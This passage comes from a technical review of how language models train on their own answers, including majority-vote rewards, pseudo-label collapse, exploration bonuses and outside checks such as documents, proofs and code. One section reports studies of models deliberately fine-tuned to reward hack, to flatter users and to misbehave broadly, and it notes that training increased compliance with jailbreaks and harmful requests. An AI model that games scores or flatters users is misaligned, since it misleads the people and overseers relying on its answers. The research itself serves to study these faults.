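| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

The trained models did more than reproduce their initial majority votes. On AMC, the average accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter model's single answers after training was more than 20 points higher than its majority-vote accuracy before training. This is possible because each vote uses the current model, so what the model learns on one problem can correct the label on another. Training on one test also raised scores on the others.

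Part of the gain probably has little to do with the labels. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies on faulty rewards, reports that random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for rewards based on the true answers. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reconstruct the rest for 54.6% of them, so it had very likely seen the test in its training data. Llama-3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%, which makes its gain of 15.1 points harder to explain that way.

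The models also learned to finish their answers. On the easiest fifth of the difficulty scale in MATH-500, the average response from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. Responses were limited to 3,072 tokens, so many of the model's answers before training were probably cut off.

The gains were smallest on GPQA, which depends more on factual knowledge than the other tests do, and one model got slightly worse on it. On MATH-500, the gains fell from 45.4 points on the easiest problems to 16.8 on the hardest. Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on harder problems to a lack of prior knowledge, since a model that can't solve a problem doesn't produce useful answers for the vote to choose from.

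### How wrong labels can give right rewards

Zuo and colleagues found that when Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the majority answers used as labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct.

Both figures can be true because a reward is correct whenever it matches the reward the true answer would have given. A wrong sample should get 0, and it does unless it happens to match the wrong label. The untrained model's wrong answers were so scattered that even the most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions. Most wrong samples therefore missed the wrong label and correctly got 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit". A correct label makes every reward correct, so all the errors came from the 63% of questions with wrong labels, where about 13% of the rewards must have been wrong on average.

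In the Super Bowl example, the label is also wrong, but so are nine of the ten rewards. The six samples that answer 2011 wrongly receive a reward, the three that answer 2016 wrongly receive none, and the one that answers 2022 correctly receives none.

The 92% figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because the model was right only about 13% of the time. Giving every sample a reward of 0 would have been correct about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing. What the model learns depends heavily on which samples earn a 1, and when the label is wrong, every sample that earns a 1 is wrong too. GRPO gives these samples more weight when they are rare. Each gets a weight of about +2.2 if a sixth of the samples match the label, compared with +0.82 if six in ten match.

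The better explanation for the early gains is that a wrong label does little harm when the model had almost no chance of answering correctly. Training replaces many different wrong answers with a single one, so accuracy on that question barely changes. Accuracy rises on questions with correct labels. Wrong labels reduce accuracy on questions where the correct answer was in the minority but still came up fairly often, as in the Super Bowl example.

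Confident factual errors are likely to resemble that example more than AIME. When a model is confident in a false date, its samples agree on that date. Multiple-choice questions have a similar problem, because wrong answers can't vary much when there are only four options.

### The reward rises while accuracy falls

He, Zuo and colleagues ran majority-vote training for longer and on much more data, about 17,000 mathematics problems, with a small Qwen3 model. At first, this training matched or beat training with the true answers on three competition tests. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while the share of correct rewards and the test scores fell. Gupta and Joshi report that in one such run, the share of correct rewards dropped from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 updates.

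The one-question example predicts this. As the samples for a question come to agree, more of them earn a reward, whatever they agree on. Once all ten samples give 2011, the reward is at its maximum and every reward goes to a wrong answer. A developer who watched only the reward would think the run was going well.

He, Zuo and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by varying the temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for drift. Nearly every setting eventually failed, and the most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes through the data. The starting model mattered more. The share of correct rewards fell to near zero by update 40 for the Llama-3.1-8B base model and by update 200 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, but it stayed above 0.8 throughout for a Qwen model that had already learned to reason from a stronger model's solutions.

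Rewarding the model's confidence directly also failed. One reward was the probability of the whole answer, which falls as tokens are added, so the model learned to write very short answers. Two others averaged confidence over the tokens, and the model learned to repeat itself, since a repeated phrase is easy to predict.

He, Zuo and colleagues tested whether training corrects errors or only strengthens existing preferences. They trained the model separately on each of 25 problems, using its average confidence in its own tokens as the reward. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model became more confident in its initial answer.

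Training stayed stable for 600 updates with 32 or 128 problems, but not with 512 or more. He, Zuo and colleagues then chose 32 problems on which almost every majority answer was wrong. The model's answers to these problems became consistent but wrong, yet its scores on two other mathematics tests rose. They attribute this to a small set changing the model only locally. Consistent with this, the KL divergence from the original model was about half as large with 32 problems as with 512.

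This kind of stability is less useful for factual questions, because a model can learn a method that helps elsewhere from a wrong solution but not from a false date. The 32 wrong answers were acceptable only because nobody needed the answers to those problems.

An average score can also hide the damage. Gupta and Joshi cite results from *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which three models together lost 21.6% of the problems and newly learned only 0.7%, while the accuracy of single answers stayed flat or rose. This can happen because a problem that goes from six correct samples in ten to all ten raises the average more than a problem that goes from three to none lowers it. The first problem hardly needed the training, since a vote would already have got it right, while the second no longer gets any correct answers.

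The majority answer is wrong more often on some tests than on others. Gupta and Joshi report that in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), it was wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 problems and 73% of AIME 2024 problems.

### Keeping the right answer in play

Rewarding variety as well as agreement is one way to resist this collapse. Hwang and Hwang (November 2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out what this kind of exploration can and can't achieve. They model training on a single question as a smooth flow of probability between *n* possible answers. In the simplest case, the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it, and an exploration term of strength *c* pulls all the answers towards equal probability.

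If *c* is below 1/*n*, the model ends up favouring one answer, and that is almost always the one that led at the start. If *c* is above *n*/(4(*n* − 1)), every answer ends up equally likely. Between these two boundaries, the result depends on the starting probabilities. When one answer leads and the others are equal, the leading answer's final probability *M* satisfies

$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

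With three possible answers, the boundaries are 0.333 and 0.375. In the Super Bowl example, a *c* of 0.3 would leave 2011 with a probability of 0.72, and 2016 and 2022 with 0.14 each. The correct year could still be sampled, but it would no longer be more likely than the other wrong year. A *c* of 0.4 would give all three years a probability of one third.

No value of *c* makes 2016 more probable than 2011. Before 2016 could overtake 2011, the two would have to be equally probable. But the reward and the exploration term both treat the answers alike, so two equally probable answers get the same update and stay equally probable. Hwang and Hwang prove this for any such combination of terms, including bonuses for rare answers and for high entropy (a more even spread of probability).

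*Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* also uses a bonus for rare answers. To see how large such a bonus must be to favor a rare answer, suppose seven of eight sampled answers are 2011 and one is 2016. Each answer gets a reward of 1 if it matches the majority, plus a bonus of *c* log(8/*n*), where *n* is the number of samples with that answer and log is the natural logarithm. Each 2011 answer then gets 1 + *c* log(8/7), and the 2016 answer gets *c* log 8, so the 2016 answer gets a higher reward only if *c* is above 1/log 7, or about 0.51. If the one rare answer were 2022 instead of 2016, it would get the same bonus.

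That threshold holds if the bonus is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation. If it is added afterwards, Hwang and Hwang calculate that a group of eight needs a *c* of about 1.4 to keep a model from collapsing and about 1.55 to recover one that has already collapsed.

They tested this with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the initial majority answer was wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, between 66% and 79% of the problems they counted had collapsed onto one answer after 200 updates. When they applied the bonus before the division, with *c* set to 0.6, at most 2% had. Applying the same bonus after the division didn't prevent the collapse.

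| | Untrained | Majority vote only | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy of one answer | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 |
| At least one of 32 answers correct | – | 0.561 | 0.710 |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate model | 0.603 | 0.526 | 0.569 |

The bonus kept the correct answer available on many more problems but removed nearly all the improvement in single answers. In the last row, where a separate reward model chose among 32 solutions, the untrained model did best, so neither kind of training was worth doing here if a selector was available. However, the problems were unusually unfavorable to majority voting, and the results come from one small model.

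The theory also treats each question separately, whereas a real model uses the same weights for all of them. In another of Hwang and Hwang's tests, which used single-letter answers, the leading answer to some questions did change because of what the model was learning from other questions. Such changes don't particularly tend towards the correct answer. To reliably overturn a wrong majority, training needs a signal based on evidence that separates the answers, such as a label from a person, a checked proof or a document. The loss on closed-book pairs includes such a signal when the document helps.

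### Consistency training on models with known faults

Agreement can reinforce bad behaviour as well as false facts. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested this on 108 "model organisms", which are open models of 7 to 70 billion weights that the researchers had fine-tuned to misbehave in a known way. Each had one of four faults:

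- Reward hacking is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored, for example by hard-coding the results that a test expects.
- Emergent misalignment is broad harmful behaviour that follows from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- Sycophancy here meant confirming a user's wrong answer to a problem about greatest common divisors.
- Spurious correlation meant judging restaurant reviews by an irrelevant cue, such as whether they mentioned the ambiance.

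Africa and Mani then applied seven kinds of consistency training. In five of them, the model writes new answers and trains on them. Depending on the method, it chooses the most probable of three samples, lets a ranking model choose among answers from different sampling procedures, keeps only answers that agree across formats, revises its own draft, or puts its own score before the answer. The other two methods pair a plain prompt with one containing a cue that brings out the fault. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) trains the model to give its plain-prompt answer to the prompt with the cue. Activation consistency training (ACT) trains the model's internal activations on the two prompts to match.

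The first column below gives the share of runs, across all seven methods, in which the fault became less common. The other columns give the average change in how often the fault appeared, in percentage points. The last column is for a control with no consistency mechanism, where the model trains on its single most likely answer to each prompt.

| Fault | Runs with less of it | ACT | BCT | Control |
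|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 | −48.5 | −7.1 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 | −17.5 | −0.8 |
| Spurious correlation | 50% | +9.5 | −13.2 | – |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 | +10.0 | −0.7 |

Reward hacking and emergent misalignment mostly fell, and sycophancy mostly rose. The 63% figure for reward hacking depends a lot on ACT and BCT, which reduced it in 39 of their 40 runs. Africa and Mani report 602 runs in total, but their counts for the four faults add up to 682. This fits if the pooled figures include 160 runs of ACT and BCT. In that case, the other five methods together reduced reward hacking in only about 53% of their runs.

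Judged by the direction of change, the control did about as well as those five methods at reducing reward hacking and emergent misalignment. It reduced reward hacking in 70% of its runs and emergent misalignment in 80%, although emergent misalignment fell by less than one point on average. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from training on the model's own text rather than from agreement. The control didn't increase sycophancy, whereas choosing the most probable sample raised it by 4.2 points and revising a draft raised it by 7.8.

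Africa and Mani offer a theorem about when choosing among samples makes a fault worse. The model writes *k* answers, and the one with the highest score *s* becomes the training target. Let η(*s*) be the probability that an answer with that score has the fault:

$$\eta(s)=\Pr(\text{fault}\mid\text{score}=s)$$

If η, the chance that an answer with a given score has the fault, never falls as the score rises, then the chosen answer has the fault at least as often as a random sample does, and increasing *k* never lowers that rate. If η never rises with the score, the chosen answer has the fault no more often than a random sample does. This is because the best of more answers tends to have a higher score, and its chance of having the fault is η at that score.

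A confident error fits the first case whenever the score is the model's own confidence. Suppose the error is answering 2011, the probabilities are the same as before, and answers are scored by those probabilities. The model answers 2011 in 60% of samples, but the highest-scoring of three samples is 2011 unless all three are something else, so the error makes up 94% of the training targets.

In the experiments, though, the score was usually only weakly related to misbehaviour. The rate of misbehaviour mostly varied by less than ten points between the lowest-scoring and highest-scoring tenths of the answers. For reward hacking in Llama-3.1-8B, training on one unselected answer had about the same effect as training on the best of up to 16. Africa and Mani conclude that the main cause was the general shift in the kind of text the models trained on. They still attribute the rise in sycophancy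 to selection and scoring, but the results only partly support this. The method that revises a draft, which doesn't choose among samples, raised sycophancy more than choosing the most probable sample did.

Africa and Mani explain the difference between the faults by saying that sycophancy is coherent and reward hacking is brittle. The sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of validation and praise, while the reward hacks varied from one answer to the next. When an 8B and a 70B model answered the same prompts, the distributions of their answers differed about ten times as much for reward hacking as for sycophancy. Training for agreement would then strengthen a consistent habit and remove an inconsistent one. By this account, it would also strengthen a false belief that a model repeats in every sample, as it does sycophancy. But Africa and Mani didn't test false beliefs, and their explanation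 rests on a comparison of only two faults.

Sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points in Llama base models, which had no earlier training to follow instructions, but hardly changed in their instruction-tuned versions. In exploratory runs, reward hacking rose in 70-billion-parameter models, whereas it had fallen in smaller ones, although each setting had only one run.

As a side effect, models became more compliant with harmful requests. Their average score on StrongREJECT, which measures this compliance on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. An agreement reward would not have shown this increase either.

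### When the context is a user's mistaken opinion

BCT and ACT made sycophancy worse in these experiments, but Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind had earlier used the same two methods to reduce it (*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, 2025). They took multiple-choice questions and added a sentence in which the user says they prefer a particular wrong answer. The model first answered each question without that sentence, and was then trained to give the same answer with it.

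Closed-book training uses the answer the model gives with the document as the target, whereas training a model to resist a mistaken opinion in the prompt uses the answer it gives without the opinion. Irpan and colleagues include a DPO baseline built the second way, with the answer to the plain prompt as chosen and the answer to the prompt with the added text as rejected.

Both BCT and ACT made several of Google's open Gemma models and its commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt the user's answer on MMLU. BCT did better than ordinary fine-tuning on answers from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older and weaker model. Since the targets come from the model itself, they are only as good as its current answers to plain questions.

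The same approach worked against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. On one test, BCT cut the share of harmful requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered from 67.8% to 2.9%. ACT reduced this share less but rarely made the model refuse harmless requests. For this experiment, Irpan and colleagues kept only examples where the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, so they had checked that the plain request got the better response.

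Africa and Mani attribute the conflict between their results and those of Irpan and colleagues to the state of the models before training. Irpan and colleagues started with normal models, whose answers to plain questions were usually not sycophantic. Africa and Mani's model organisms were already so sycophantic that even their answers to plain prompts often showed it. Those answers became the training targets, so training for consistency spread the sycophancy. This explanation is plausible, but neither group tested both kinds of starting model.

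The choice of target can matter more than the choice of loss. Suppose a model answers a plain question correctly with probability 0.80 and gives a particular wrong answer with probability 0.10. When a user suggests that wrong answer, the probabilities become 0.40 and 0.55. Other answers make up the remainder in both cases. With β at 0.5 and the plain-prompt answer as the chosen response, the ideal DPO solution raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.40 to 0.88 when the user's opinion is in the prompt. If someone instead treated the opinion as a document and trained the plain-prompt answer towards the answer given with that document, using the same loss and the same two sets of answers, the probability of answering the plain question correctly would fall from 0.80 to 0.06.

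A passage about the Super Bowl is much stronger evidence about its date than a user's unsupported guess, and this difference determines which answer should be the training target. Irpan and colleagues made every suggested answer wrong, so that training toward the model's answer to the plain question was the right direction. This requires an answer key, even though the training targets need no labels. But real users are sometimes right, and if a user corrects a model's false date while the target is still the model's answer to the plain question, the model learns to keep its error despite the correction.

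Many real prompts fall between a reliable document and a bare opinion. A user may paste in a news report, quote a forum post or remember the date because they were at the game. Always trusting the added text would teach the model some users' mistakes, but always ignoring it would discard some corrections. For pairs like these, someone has to judge the evidence case by case before labeling one answer as chosen.

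## Checks that bring in evidence from outside the model

Anyone training on a preference pair first needs to check whether the chosen answer should be preferred. A confidence filter detects answers that change from sample to sample, and a consistency check detects claims that contradict the model's other beliefs. Neither detects an error that the model makes repeatedly across samples and that fits its other beliefs. Detecting such an error requires a document, a correct label, a proof or a program's output, and each of these misses different errors.

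### Filtering by confidence

Yeo, Ferdinan and colleagues (2024), in *Self-training Large Language Models through Knowledge Detection*, built the same kind of pairs as Autonomous Learning but trained only on questions that the model seemed not to know. GPT-3.5 wrote 5,780 questions from Wikipedia articles. For each one, the model wrote a reference answer *y** with the passage in its prompt, always taking the most likely token. It then wrote ten random samples with the passage and ten without it. A small separate model estimated the probability *C* that two answers contradict each other, which gives two averages:

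$$S_L=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} C\big(y^*,\,y_i^{\text{with}}\big),\qquad S_K=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} C\big(y^*,\,y_i^{\text{without}}\big)$$

The filter drops a question if *S_L* is above 0.5, which means the model's reading of the passage is unsteady, or if *S_K* is below 0.5, which means the model's memory already agrees with the reference answer. For each remaining question, the reference answer is the chosen response, and the closed-book sample that contradicts it most is the rejected one.

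Filtering the pairs preserved the models' earlier abilities. On five general benchmarks, DPO on all the pairs lowered three models' average scores by 1.5 to 2.2 points, while DPO on the filtered pairs raised each by 0.2. When GPT-4 compared answers to questions about new articles, it preferred those from Llama-2-7B trained on the filtered pairs 40.4% of the time and those from the model before DPO 9.9% of the time. When Yeo and colleagues instead built the pairs from closed-book samples alone, favouring the most consistent answer, those figures were 25.4% and 22.8%, so most of the benefit came from the document.

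The steadiness test removed only 40 of the 5,780 questions for the 7B model and 26 for the 13B model. A model that misreads a passage the same way every time passes the test.

The table shows the results of both tests on three of the earlier examples. Two answers count as contradictory whenever they differ.

| Document | Reference answer | *S_L* | *S_K* | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | Correct | 0.10 | 0.80 | Keeps the pair |
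| Misread, in line with an existing error | Wrong | 0.15 | 0.30 | Drops the pair |
| False, against a correct memory | Wrong | 0.10 | 0.90 | Keeps the pair |

The filter keeps a training pair only if the model's closed-book answer differs from its answer with the document. When the model misreads a document as supporting an error it already makes, the two answers match and the filter drops the pair. This keeps training from strengthening the error, but the error stays in the model and counts as knowledge. The filter also keeps false documents as readily as helpful ones. If a false document contradicts a correct closed-book answer, the pair trains the model away from that answer.

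Such filters also depend on the model's confidence changing along with its knowledge. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*, tested this on checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in pre-training. They took the probability of the model's top answer as its confidence and measured AUC, the chance that a randomly picked right answer has higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. For Marin 8B on questions from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the AUC was 0.886 overall and 0.760 on the questions that one checkpoint got right and another got wrong. Trusting later checkpoints more, without looking at the answers, scored 0.735 on those same questions.

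A fairer measure gives equal weight to facts the model gained and facts it lost. By that measure, the checkpoint with the right answer was the more confident of the two only 63% to 68% of the time, across three models and two sets of questions.

Confidence scores from an earlier checkpoint can look more reliable than they are. On another set of trivia questions, these scores had an AUC above 0.8, because easy questions mostly stay easy. On the questions whose answers had changed, their AUC was exactly 0.5, because each question had the same score for both checkpoints. A filter that scores every question once, before training, has the same weakness. Recomputing the scores helps, but training on a model's own answers can raise its confidence directly, so confidence may be a worse guide to correctness during this training than during pre-training.

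### Checking a passage against existing beliefs

In *Learn by Surprise, Commit by Proof* (Choi, 2026), the model examines a passage before learning it. The method flags passages whose words have unusually low probability under the model. The model then writes a chain of questions and answers about each passage and checks every answer against its existing knowledge. Some questions cover background, some test each causal step in the passage, and others cover what else would follow if the passage were true. Failing a background question has no effect, but failing either of the other kinds ends the chain.

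The number of questions passed, *k*, sets how strongly the model learns. It does so through a setting of the AdamW optimizer, unrelated to the β in DPO:

$$\beta_2 = 0.999\,r^{k}$$

AdamW shrinks its updates according to a running average of past squared gradients. A lower β₂ reduces the weight of older gradients in that average faster, so new material has more effect. The constant *r* is at most 1, and when it equals 1, every passage gets the same treatment.

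Choi tested Qwen3-14B on 20 true passages about discoveries made after its training and 19 passages that each contained one plausible falsehood. Surprise flagged all 39, so it did not separate the two groups. The questions did hardly any better, since 14 of the 20 true passages and 13 of the 19 false ones passed the whole chain. Choi says that the check measures consistency rather than truth, and that it misses a false conclusion assembled from true parts.

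The method did protect related knowledge. On the questions close to the falsehoods, of which there were only ten, accuracy fell from 90% to 76% after ordinary fine-tuning on the raw passages. It was 93% with *r* at 0.98 and still 90% with *r* at 1, so most of the protection seems to come from training on questions and answers instead of raw text. The model also learned less about the new discoveries, with accuracy on direct questions rising from 42% to 47%, compared with 61% after ordinary fine-tuning.

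A check of this kind could reject a true correction. Doctors long blamed stomach ulcers on stress and acid, and many thought bacteria couldn't survive in the stomach. Suppose a model trained only on text from that time is given a passage that attributes many ulcers to a bacterium. It generates a question about whether bacteria can live in stomach acid, answers no, and ends the chain. The model then learns the passage only weakly, along with a statement that it couldn't confirm the claim. A stricter version of the method discards the passage.

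Choi's passages include facts the model knew, new discoveries and falsehoods, but no true corrections of something the model wrongly believed. There are signs that such corrections would be a problem. Six of the 20 true discoveries failed partway, and Phi-4, another 14B model, rejected almost everything, including genuine discoveries. Gemma 3 27B, by contrast, accepted most of the false passages.

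Most documents can be compared with other documents. Choi argues that the newest findings can be checked only against a model's own knowledge, which may be true of a result published yesterday. When a passage contradicts an old belief, looking for a second source is better than learning less from the passage.

### Taking the answers from documents

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SPICE*, use documents to supply the answers in reinforcement learning. One model plays two roles. As the Challenger, it reads a document and writes a question with an answer. As the Reasoner, it tries the question eight times without the document and earns a reward of 1 for each attempt that matches the Challenger's answer. If a share *p* of the attempts match, the Challenger's reward is

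$$r_C=\exp\left(-\frac{\big(p(1-p)-0.25\big)^2}{0.02}\right)$$

This reward equals 1 when half the attempts match and 0.04 when all or none do, so the Challenger learns to write questions that the Reasoner can answer only some of the time.

Liu and colleagues compared the method with two kinds of self-play that use no documents. In R-Zero, the model invents its own questions and trains on pseudo-labels. In Absolute Zero, the model writes programming tasks and checks the answers by running code. The table gives the average score on eleven tests of mathematics and general reasoning.

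| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | OctoThinker-3B | OctoThinker-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.8 | 43.0 | 14.7 | 20.5 |
| R-Zero | 39.5 | 46.3 | 20.3 | 29.9 |
| Absolute Zero | 40.7 | 46.5 | 21.7 | 29.4 |
| SPICE | 44.9 | 48.7 | 25.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE beats R-Zero by 2.4 to 5.4 points, but the two methods differ in more than their use of documents. Removing the documents from SPICE is a cleaner test, and it lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 43.9 to 40.7.

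Better answers are one likely reason for the gain. Liu and colleagues note that the accuracy of R-Zero's pseudo-labels fell from 79% to 63% during training. They don't report the accuracy of their own document-based answers, so the greater variety of questions may have contributed as much to the gain. The tests measured reasoning, not recall of the documents.

The Challenger's answer will still be wrong if the document is false or the Challenger misreads it. The Challenger's reward only partly protects against this. If none of the Reasoner's attempts match the wrong answer, the Challenger earns almost nothing and the Reasoner learns nothing from the question. But if the attempts split evenly between the correct answer and the Challenger's wrong one, the Challenger earns the full reward and the Reasoner moves towards the error.

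### Buying true labels for a few questions

A correct label can expose an error even when the model is confident, but labels cost money. Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, studied how to use a limited number of correct labels during majority-vote training. They first confirmed that wrong majority labels cause the usual collapse. Performance stayed stable when they left the questions with those labels out of training.

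Their rule for choosing questions is the corrective advantage gap,

$$s=\lVert A-\tilde{A}\rVert_2$$

where *A* lists the weights that GRPO would give the samples under the true label, and *Ã* lists the weights under the majority label. Take the ten Super Bowl samples again, with six for 2011, three for 2016 and one for 2022. The true label changes the weight of each 2011 answer from +0.82 to −0.65, and that of each 2016 answer from −1.22 to +1.53. The gap is 6.0, close to the maximum of 6.3 for ten samples. If none of the other four samples were correct, the gap would be 3.2. If the majority were right, it would be zero.

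The gap is also zero if all ten samples are 2011, so the rule never uses a label on the most confident errors. This makes sense for GRPO, which can only reweight answers that the model gives. Under either label, all ten samples would get the same reward, so the model would learn nothing. Closed-book training doesn't have this limit, because the document can supply an answer that the model never gives from memory.

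Computing the gap requires the true label, so Wang, Lu and colleagues trained two small classifiers to predict the gap from the model's internal states, the lengths of its answers and the spread of those answers. Their method, CARE, keeps the majority label for the questions where the first classifier rates it as most reliable. Of the remaining questions, it gets true labels for those with the largest predicted gaps and drops the others. The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics tests. All rows except the first and last use true labels for 20% of the questions.

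| Labels | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| True labels for random questions | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| True labels where the actual gap is largest | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| True labels for all | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

CARE closes 55% to 88% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. Labelling a random 20% of the questions doesn't help at all, because the other 80% keep their majority labels, including the wrong ones.

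CARE only predicts the gap, yet it beats a method that is given the actual gap. That method keeps every remaining majority label, whereas CARE drops the doubtful ones. The competing methods also improved when Wang, Lu and colleagues removed the majority-labelled questions from them, so discarding doubtful labels matters a great deal, perhaps as much as choosing which labels to buy. CARE still keeps a wrong majority label if the first classifier rates it as reliable.

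### Proofs and programs

In mathematics, a program can sometimes replace the human labeller. In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) take the majority answer among a model's samples and try to prove it correct in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. If the proof succeeds, the samples with that answer earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0. Checking only the majority answer reduces the number of answers that need proving. Gupta and Joshi report that this method matched training on the true answers in three models. For one of them, the average over nine benchmarks was 35.40 with proofs and 35.56 with true answers.

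Lean certifies only that a proof establishes a formal statement. A model first translates the problem and the proposed answer into that statement, and if the translation is wrong, Lean can approve a valid proof of the wrong statement. Chen, Fu and colleagues expect translation errors mainly to keep correct answers from being approved. But Gupta and Joshi put the precision of the whole process at 84.5%, so about 15% of the approved answers were wrong.

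A failed proof is harder to interpret, since the answer may be wrong or the prover may simply not have found a proof. Chen, Fu and colleagues then penalize the majority answer and reward the more popular of the remaining answers. With *α* as the majority's share of the samples and *c* as the strength of the penalty, the rewards are

$$r_i=\begin{cases}-c\alpha+c\alpha^2 & \text{for the majority answer}\\ \alpha(z_i-\bar z)+c\alpha^2 & \text{for any other answer}\end{cases}$$

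Here *z_i* is the share of the other minority samples that agree with sample *i*, and *z̄* is the average of these shares. If the samples split six, three and one, and *c* is 0.5, each sample of the second most common answer earns 0.28 and every other sample earns −0.12. This keeps an unproved majority from growing, but it rewards the second most common answer without evidence for it and penalizes a correct majority whenever the prover fails.

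*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* uses a weaker check on every sample. A small model turns each solution into a Python program, and if the program's output matches the solution's answer, that solution counts as several votes, typically five, instead of one. This method beat plain majority-vote training in all 15 combinations of model and test. On AIME 2024, for example, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.8% instead of 15.8%.

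Only 25% to 39% of the solutions that passed the check were correct. The check still helps because correct solutions pass more often than wrong ones. The published accuracy, precision and recall imply that 41% to 59% of correct solutions passed, compared with about 20% to 23% of wrong ones. This also explains why counting only the solutions that passed worked less reliably than giving them extra votes.

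A check this noisy can overturn only narrow majorities. Suppose correct solutions pass 52% of the time and wrong ones 21%. If five samples give the wrong answer and four give the right one, the right answer wins on average, by 12.3 weighted votes to 9.2. If the split is six to three, the wrong answer wins on average, by 11.0 to 9.2. In the experiments, the check changed the label on only 5.4% of AIME questions, even though the majority was wrong on most of them.

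Exact checks do much better. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, a solver can test a solution directly. Majority-vote training on these puzzles lowered a small model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the solver raised it to 78.5%. But a program can't compute the date of a football game, so for most facts the outside evidence has to come from documents or people.

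### Auditing a sample of pairs

Developers can learn what closed-book training will do with a dataset without labeling all of it. They can have a person mark both answers right or wrong in a few hundred randomly chosen pairs, which sorts the pairs into four groups.

| Context-supplied answer | Closed-book answer | What the DPO loss does | What to do with such pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Moves the model from an error towards a fact | Keep them |
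| Right | Right | Teaches style and makes a true answer less likely | Drop or reverse them |
| Wrong | Right | Moves the model from a fact towards an error | Remove them and find the cause |
| Wrong | Wrong | Rewords the same error, or replaces it with another | Remove them and find a better source |

The person should check the answers against a second source as well as the document, because the document may be false. A judge model can speed up the sorting, but one like Yamamoto and Kawahara's factual-agreement judge compares an answer with a reference, which may also be wrong. If a long response contains the correct answer, gold, followed by a false date, the date needs its own mark.

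The third cell deserves the most attention, and average accuracy doesn't show how large it is. The accuracy gained by adding the document equals the share of pairs in the first cell minus the share in the third. A dataset with 30% of its pairs in the first cell and 5% in the third has the same 25-point gain as one with 40% and 15%, but training on the second teaches the model three times as many new errors.

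The audit should use the pairs that remain after any filtering. Suppose that 30% of the pairs are in the first cell, 50% in the second, 5% in the third and 15% in the fourth, and that the two answers make the same error in two thirds of the fourth cell's pairs. A filter that drops every pair whose answers agree would remove 60% of the data, nearly all of it for good reason. It would also raise the third cell's share from 5% of the original pairs to 12.5% of those that remain.

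A small sample can't rule out a rare problem. If 4 pairs out of 200 fall in the third cell, the true share is probably between 0.5% and 5%. If none of 300 do, the true share could still be about 1%, which would be 500 harmful pairs in a dataset of 50,000. If the current model writes new pairs during training, each new batch needs its own sample.

The distillation loss has no rejected answer, so only the context-supplied answer needs a mark. With either loss, asking the model each audited question several times after training, without the context, shows whether the wrong targets have become more common among its answers.
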